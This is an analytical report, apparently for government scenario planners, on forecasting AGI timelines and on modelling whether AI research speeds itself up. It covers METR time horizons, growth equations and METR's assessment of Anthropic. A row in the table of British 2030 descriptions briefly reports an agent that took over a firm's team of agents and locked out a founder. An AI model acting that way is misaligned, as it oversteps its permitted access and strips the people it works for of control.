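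Doubling the time a task takes a human also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Models could therefore progress through these lengths quickly, and they did so at about the time the trend seemed to accelerate. This can't fully explain the acceleration, because OpenAI's o1 already had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. From there, even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of under five months. The research organisation Epoch AI also finds a clear acceleration in several measures since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. For software tasks that a computer can score, a doubling time of four to five months is now a better assumption than seven.

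Nobody can tell from these data when the growth will end. METR sees no sign of a slowdown, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too.

### What the measure leaves out

A 50% success rate is too low for most work in which mistakes are expensive. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's formula gives both figures if β is 1, and the same curve then gives 1 hour 47 minutes at 90% and less than 10 minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks. Requiring an 80% success rate on month-long tasks instead of 50% adds two doublings, or 8 to 14 months. Starting from Mythos Preview, AI would reach that level in early 2028 at the fast rate and mid-2029 at the slow one.

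METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's own list of differences to argue that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about the automation of office work. A computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce and few mistakes have serious consequences. METR also times people who are new to the task, so a "two-hour" task is one that takes a new hire two hours. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

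Developers have begun to publish figures on how well AI agents do real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

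Naam uses these data and similar ones from Google to argue that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that at 80% success, agents manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of this gap comes from who does the timing, since an expert who knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need. Adjusting for this could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, which is harder to explain away. A team should therefore treat the dates in the table as the earliest that AI might do real work of the same length.

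Time horizons also don't account for cost. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models an already highly optimised program for training a small language model and asked them to make it faster. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and above $3,300 people were better value than any of the models. The best models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, now have stronger successors.

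### Surveys, platforms, computing power and developers

Trend extrapolation gives a date for one kind of task. For AGI as a whole, teams usually rely on people's judgements, which can depend more on the definition of AGI than on the evidence. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two similar-sounding milestones were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues add that even with the same definition, the wording of the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, several times the period the British scenarios cover. A survey is good evidence of how much a profession disagrees and which way opinion is moving, but it can't fix a date to within five years.

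A threshold that covers every task or occupation is very demanding. If a team defined AGI as AI that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation, for example, falling short in one would be enough to delay it. The 2023 survey is also dated, since researchers answered it well before the results of 2026. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

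Forecasting platforms update continuously, which is useful for a fast-moving subject. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts on the platform Metaculus once put both "weak" and "strong" AGI about 50 years away, but by 2025 they put both about five years away, around 2030. Each question has written criteria for when AGI has arrived, so a team must check that they match its own threshold. No one knows how accurate these forecasts are, because no AGI forecasts have been resolved yet.

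Forecasts based on computing power start from growth in chips, investment and training runs. These trends are fairly regular, and Sarma and colleagues count them among the better inputs to a forecast. It is harder to predict how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed this acceleration. Its cause is still disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

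Planners can't ignore what developers say, because developers know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen. Some heads of leading laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028. But these companies have investors to attract, and OpenAI's target only states what it intends to do. Its monthly success rates are far more useful to a planner because they can go down as well as up.

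The earliest dates now come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. In November, all of its forecasters said that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* and puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

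METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest reason for the forecasters' shift. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objected that the assessment "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

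| Evidence | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| METR trend from 12 hours | Month-long software tasks, half the time | 2027 to 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, 2025 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI | Around 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
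| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Machines better than people at every task | 2060 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Much of this spread would remain even if everyone agreed about the pace of AI, because the rows describe different events. An assumed AGI date of 2029 or 2030 is early compared with the surveys and late compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. That is reasonable for a transform scenario, as long as the team doesn't present the date as the middle of expert opinion.

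### What AI can do in December 2026

A team also has to start from what AI can do now, which changes quickly. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published its descriptions of 2030, and by December AI had already met some of them.

The clearest case is mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI also speeds up AI research, with people still in charge.

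AI remains less dependable at ordinary work. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* describes a November test by VentureBeat, in which testers planted five kinds of fault in a real program of about 8,400 lines. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, repaired them in 10 of 15 attempts. None of the four models tested solved the hardest problem, in which two faults hid each other.

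AI models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

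| British description of 2030 | Scenario or level | December 2026 | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supports science but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself | Lowest capability level | Out of date for mathematics | Mowshowitz: the Riemann hypothesis |
| AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Met | The Indian Express: progress 1.9 times as fast at Anthropic, with people in control |
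| Agents plan, delegate and check each other's work | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Partly met | Mowshowitz: one firm runs a team of agents, but an agent took it over and locked out a founder |
| AI outperforms experts in software and writes nearly all code | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Partly met | OpenAI: 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours; Playtech: 10 of 15 repairs |
| Skilled people are still better at open-ended work | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Still true | Newsroom America: no useful test designs |
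| AI can automate most tasks of a remote worker | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Not met | Naam: 80% success only up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI |
| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Not met | Newsroom America: behind people on judgement |

In the slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, but AI has already reached or passed parts of what they describe for 2030. A department that uses them now should either move the slowdown to 2027 or describe more capable systems. Take-Off does not need this change because its AI is still well beyond today's.

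### Whether present methods are enough

The disagreement over dates stems from a dispute about whether developers can reach AGI by continuing with present methods. Developers now train large models on huge amounts of data, improve them with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and give them tools such as programs that run code. The dispute was originally about scaling, meaning whether larger models and more computing power would be enough by themselves.

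People who think present methods are enough can point out that growth on measurable tasks has not slowed, and that METR found no significant bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further progress. Exponential growth also closes large gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold shortfall takes fewer than seven doublings to close. Their best argument is that present methods need only produce an AI good enough at research to find whatever else AGI requires.

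Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, replies that the METR graph covers only software, at a success rate nobody would accept in practice. He attributes many recent gains to code interpreters, automatic checks and other conventional software around the model, and so sees no proof that scaling will continue to work. Whether an ability comes from the model or its tools matters little to a planner, because an office would use both together, but it does matter for extrapolation, since developers may benefit only once from adding a good set of tools.

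The sceptics' most serious point is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can tell success from failure, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to confirm, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction. An AI would need that skill to find the missing method.

The results of 2026 have weakened only part of the sceptical case. The Riemann hypothesis result makes it hard to maintain that these systems can't produce important new ideas. But a computer can check a proof line by line, and Anthropic's first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for such proofs. The result is therefore little evidence of how the systems perform on work that nobody can check automatically. On that kind of work, METR's tests of judgement support the sceptics, while OpenAI's figures count against them, because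 success doubled on real research tasks, which are less tidy than a benchmark. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, and said that much more work is needed to understand it.

A scenario team can avoid committing to one outcome by setting two dates. It might assume that AI can complete month-long projects with checkable results in 2028 and exercise expert-level judgement in 2030, then ask what a department would do in the two years between. Much of the work of ministries, from setting priorities to negotiating, can't be scored automatically, so the later date may matter more to them.

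## Modelling whether AI research speeds itself up

A transform scenario requires AI to improve faster than it does now, usually through a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and helps produce better AI, which speeds up research further. Without the loop, progress could still be fast, but it would depend on how quickly companies add researchers and chips.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Economists now attach conditions to that claim. In 2017, Philippe Aghion and colleagues worked out the circumstances in which automation could make economic growth explosive. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an early formal model of takeoff, the period of rapid capability gain after AI can do most AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*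 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow even if AI can do all AI research, because ideas may get harder to find and other inputs may run short.

### From one model to the next

The loop starts when a developer's staff use an AI model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If the model helps, they find improvements sooner, such as a better network design or training method. The developer builds these improvements into its next model, which can do more with the same computing power. That model is more useful for research, and the developer can run more copies of it.

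Loops like this are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools that engineers use to design better chips. Whether AI research takes off depends on how strong its loop is.

Better AI can strengthen the loop by doing a larger share of research tasks, or by producing more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that models of the loop should treat these two effects separately. Combining them implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper. A scenario in which a company simply runs a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher has the same problem, because it assumes that more researchers can make up for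 lower ability.

People still do part of the work. In Anthropic's account, its staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots, then let agents write whole files, and now use agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The company describes models that build and train their own successors as a future stage but gives no date.

### The growth equation

Let S be the quality of a developer's software. One way to measure it is by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. If that amount halves, S has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, released in 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

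The standard equation comes from a 1995 theory of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. λ measures how much faster progress becomes as effort grows. People often assume it is below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as S grows. If β is 1, doubling S halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

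Growth therefore slows if the number of human researchers stays fixed. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the quality of the software also doubles the research effort. S can then take the place of R:

growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

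Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of six months.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 times | The same | 0.87 times |
| Months until S is 32 times higher (5 doublings) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| Months until S is about 1,000 times higher (10 doublings) | 121 | 60 | 35 |
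| Months until S is about a million times higher (20 doublings) | 605 | 120 | 43 |
| Months until S is infinite | Never | Never | 46 |

At λ = 0.8, progress slows even though AI does all the research. At λ = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months, which is 6/(1 − 0.87).

Software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must fail before the point where it predicts that. Under the equation, each doubling takes less than a month from month 39, but training a large model can take weeks or months. Some parts of the software can also improve only so much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double that efficiency. A scenario writer who assumes this kind of growth should therefore decide how many doublings it lasts.

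Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. Acceleration therefore doesn't require a λ as high as 1.2, which may look impossible if researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, for example, growth accelerates more gently, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last.

### Estimates of λ and β

The loop accelerates by itself if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and this ratio is easier to estimate than either parameter alone. For software to improve at a steady rate, R^λ has to grow as fast as S^β, so the ratio equals the logarithmic growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort.

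Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both rates. Each year, staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, so a reasonable guess is that effort triples annually. The estimates of software progress come from Gundlach, Ho, Whitfill and their colleagues. Some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while others also cover later stages. The last two columns apply the formula to these estimates.

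| Estimate | Covers | Software progress per year | λ/β if effort grows 3 times a year | λ/β if effort grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All stages | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 1.37 |
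| Ho, 2026 | All stages | 10 times | 2.10 | 2.51 |

The ratio could be far below 1 or more than twice the threshold. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues is exactly at the threshold if effort triples each year, but a slightly different guess about how fast effort grows would put it above or below.

The estimates for pretraining alone are probably too low for this purpose. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in December, says that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A measure of pretraining alone would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

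In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. He adds that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have usually been too high. If outsiders overestimate computing power, they underestimate how much the software has improved, which again suggests a higher ratio. However, developers have also spent more on training data and other inputs that these estimates of effort leave out, and counting those inputs would lower the ratio.

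### Computing power as a second input

Researchers need a great deal of computing power to test new training methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models and 90% went into experiments. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though better algorithms have contributed more to recent models.

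A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing power becomes 1% more expensive relative to research labour, a developer minimising its costs will raise its ratio of labour to computing power by σ%. At σ = 0, it needs the two in fixed proportions, so whichever is scarcer limits how much research it can do.

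Economists usually write this as follows, here with equal weights:

R = [½ · L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is human and AI research labour, and E is computing power for experiments. At σ = 1, the formula becomes R = √(L · E). The next table shows how much R rises if labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
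| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 5.3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | No limit | No limit |

A low elasticity stops the acceleration. At σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the developer runs. Once effort stops rising, better software no longer speeds up research, but ideas still get harder to find. With β at 1, each doubling of software then takes twice as long as the last, whatever the value of λ.

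If computing power is fixed, effort grows only with the square root of S even at σ = 1, so λ must be more than twice β for growth to accelerate. The loop with λ = 1.2, which reached infinity in 46 months, would now slow down, with each doubling taking 1.32 times as long as the last.

The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a developer needs half as much computing power to train every model, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. In effect, E then grows with S, and the original equation applies again.

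Cheaper training can speed up AI research only if small experiments show what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues found much faster progress in the largest models than in small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only at large scale. A developer that has to test its ideas on ever larger models will gain less from cheaper training.

The value of σ is still unknown. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also know of no data on how much computing power developers use to run AI models for research, the input that would grow fastest in a takeoff.

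In reality, developers keep buying chips, and better AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them, which creates a second, economic loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues combine this loop with one between different research fields in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

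Six years is too long for a scenario that ends in 2030, because AI would have had to automate software research by 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. A team writing about 2030 therefore has to rely mainly on better software, while a team writing about 2040 can also include the economic loops.

### Acceleration without a takeoff

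Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reported productivity gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

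On this estimate, the loop has 9/15, or 60%, of the strength it needs to accelerate by itself. It can still speed up progress a lot, because each 1% improvement in software leads to another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on. For a loop of strength ℓ, these add up to 1/(1 − ℓ) times the first improvement, so at ℓ = 0.6, progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop. But this requires staff and chips to keep growing at their usual rates. If they stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

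A strength of 0.5 is therefore enough to double a developer's pace, though it is far from a takeoff. A doubling alone does not show that the loop now sustains itself.

This should not reassure governments much. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. At a loop strength of 0.8, progress would eventually be five times as fast, and at 0.9 it would be ten times as fast. A ministry planning for the next four years would face nearly the same problems with such a loop as with one just above the threshold.

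The strength can also fall again. If a model's overall efficiency S depends on two parts of its software according to 1/S = 1/S₁ + 1/S₂, and AI can improve only the second part, then S can rise only so far. If both parts start out equal, even an infinite improvement in the second would only double S. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

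AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work, because the feedback loop requires only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Progress inside AI laboratories could then accelerate sharply while the systems that hospitals and ministries use improve more slowly.

### Faster tasks and faster research

People measuring whether AI research speeds itself up often confuse how fast someone completes a task, how much a researcher achieves and how fast AI improves. A large gain in task speed can produce a much smaller gain in how fast AI improves.

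METR's 2025 trial is still the best-known warning about such measurements. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how METR had 16 experienced developers work on real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Most used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

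Those models are now far out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' misjudgement matters more, because much of the newer evidence also consists of people's estimates of their own speed. METR has looked for alternatives, and its *Notes* describe one attempt to find an upper limit on productivity gains by analysing 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code. METR also found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a widely used benchmark's automatic tests, so code that passes its tests may still need a lot of human work.

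*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later.

Anthropic then reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of individual researchers. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In one common economic formula, eight times as much code doubles total output if coding makes up a third of the work and the rest stays the same, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If coding makes up half, it multiplies output by 2.8. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

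The largest figure comes from Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model. In informal polls and interviews that METR drew on in the autumn, they put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5. Such answers deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found it to be weak evidence about risk because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's general difficulty in judging their own speed.

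Even if the employees are right, AI progress would be less than 12 times as fast. Suppose that the steps that take up half the time needed to develop a new model become 12 times as fast and the other steps do not change. The whole process then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 54%, of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. The unchanged steps then take up more than nine-tenths of the time, so speeding up the others further would hardly help.

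### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the most direct evidence on overall progress. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and records of who had contributed to progress. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

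The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that the figure for models from all developers was 1.4. METR says the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores showed, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

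METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for an increase from 1 to about 1.7, and other changes account for the rest. METR warns that it may have given too little weight to these other changes, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, and to the reasons Anthropic's early progress, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects have grown.

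METR also found that no bottleneck in chips, data or new ideas would significantly hold back Anthropic. This finding covers only the next 12 months, and METR has little confidence in it because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic is also still adding chips, so its experience can't show what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew much faster than the number of chips.

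Outsiders can't settle the question of bottlenecks, because the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's analysis of them. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers speed up. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would risk giving others "a roadmap". METR received no payment and could state its main conclusions freely, which is good reason to take them seriously, but planners have to trust METR's judgement.

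An earlier disclosure shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty is too large for anyone to tell exactly when a developer's speed-up passes 2.

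| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial | Early 2025 | Time per task, experienced developers | 19% longer with AI |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Early 2026 | Speed of research engineering | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Kwa | Second quarter of 2026 | Output of individual researchers | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic staff | Autumn 2026 | Their own productivity, by their own estimate | About 12 times |
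| METR's assessment | October 2025 to October 2026 | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times |

Forecasts based on this evidence differ widely. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simply extending the trend could put AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away. That assumes the loop will keep getting stronger, and a single doubling of the pace isn't enough evidence for that.

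Models that include the loop also give different dates. In February, Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research in about 2032. By November, the project's own forecasters thought that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. The milestones differ somewhat, but either date fits the published estimates of λ, β and σ.

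### What to assume in a scenario

The evidence doesn't show whether the loop will sustain itself, so a team can write the transform scenario in two versions. In the more cautious version, AI speeds up progress to two to three times its previous rate, but only while companies keep adding chips and staff. In the other, the loop sustains itself from a stated date until it reaches a stated limit.

Suppose that AI takes over AI research at the start of 2028 and that the first doubling of software quality takes six months. With λ = 1.2, β = 1 and no shortage of computing power, software is about 1,000 times better after 35 months, near the end of 2030. Over the same period, it becomes nearly 60 times better if λ is 1, and about 22 times better if λ is 0.8. Even when each doubling takes longer than the last, as it does with λ = 0.8, the gains by then are large on paper. A team has to judge separately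 how much of this improvement would carry over to abilities that are useful outside AI research.

If AI keeps making researchers more productive but the models themselves stop improving any faster, another input has become the limit, which is a sign that the assumption about computing power was wrong. Outsiders could notice this only if developers published figures for both researcher productivity and the pace of model improvement. Anthropic has started to report how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides up its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how fast developers' algorithms are improving and how much they spend on each research input, which would allow a much better estimate of λ/β.

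## Carrying the speed-up into the rest of science

Faster AI research produces better AI, but a transform scenario also requires new medicines, materials and machines. Researchers have to test most of these in the physical world, where an experiment can take months or years even if an AI designed it. Many scenario writers still assume that decades of discovery will happen in a few years.

### A century in a decade

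In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, about a century of technological progress will more likely than not happen in a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

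Their argument starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models rises about 2.5-fold and the models become about ten times as efficient to run. They call this 600 times faster growth, comparing a yearly rise of 2,400% with one of 4%. The difference hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they call parity, total effort starts to grow almost as fast as AI effort.

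They then allow for diminishing returns from duplicated work and from ideas getting harder to find. With both included, they calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold to produce a century of progress in ten years, which means nearly doubling every year.

In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time of parity and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade, which they equate to more than 300 years of progress at current rates. In their aggressive scenario, research effort grows 25-fold a year.

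The growth equation used for AI research gives a rough check on these figures. Suppose that technology has advanced steadily while research effort grew at rate n, and that effort then grows at a faster rate m until it is G times as large. The number of years of ordinary progress is

Y = ln[1 + (n/m) · (G^λ − 1)] / (λ · n)

A lower λ means more duplicated work. The other parameter, β, drops out because the historical record already shows how much extra effort steady progress has required. The table assumes that effort used to grow by 4% a year.

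| Growth in research effort over ten years | Years of progress if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.6 | If λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 times | 93 | 57 | 26 |
| 10 million times | 316 | 253 | 119 |

The first column nearly reproduces the published figures. Even with heavy duplication, the conservative scenario yields more than a century, so diminishing returns are not the argument's weak point.

The timing matters more for a scenario that ends in 2030, because most of the progress comes late in the decade. With λ = 1 and fivefold yearly growth, the first year after parity brings a little over two years of ordinary progress, the first two years bring about 12, and the first three about 35. If AI reaches parity at the start of 2029, a writer can justify about 12 years of progress by the end of 2030, before allowing for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades, though they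 think it could come much sooner.

### Where the argument is weakest

In calculating the 10 million-fold increase, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat more efficient models as if they were more researchers. As with a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher, this works only if the additional copies can solve problems that the first ones couldn't. They reply that developers could run fewer but smarter models, which would make their figure an underestimate. That is reasonable if AI keeps getting smarter after parity, but their conservative scenario allows for the least improvement of this kind.

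Their treatment of experiments is more doubtful. They start from a need for roughly 1,000 times as much thinking and raise it to 10,000 to allow for laboratory equipment, physical work and tests that nobody can rush. The extra factor of ten is an assumption. (They also give the conservative growth in AI effort as 10 million-fold in a table and "ten billion-fold" in the text, but even the smaller figure is 1,000 times what they need.)

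Whether any such allowance is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between thinking and experiments. If the two have equal weight and σ is 1, a 600-fold increase in research effort with a fixed number of experiments requires 600², or 360,000, times as much thinking, which the conservative scenario provides. If σ is 0.8, research effort can grow at most 16-fold however much thinking is added, which is too little to produce the century of progress unless laboratories also expand enormously.

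MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the slowest fields don't limit the average. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, the world could get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This is true of an average, but that century of progress would differ in kind from the last one, which by their own list included penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power. A health ministry might notice very little of a century's progress in mathematics, so a planning team needs a separate estimate of speed for each field.

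### The share of time that AI cannot shorten

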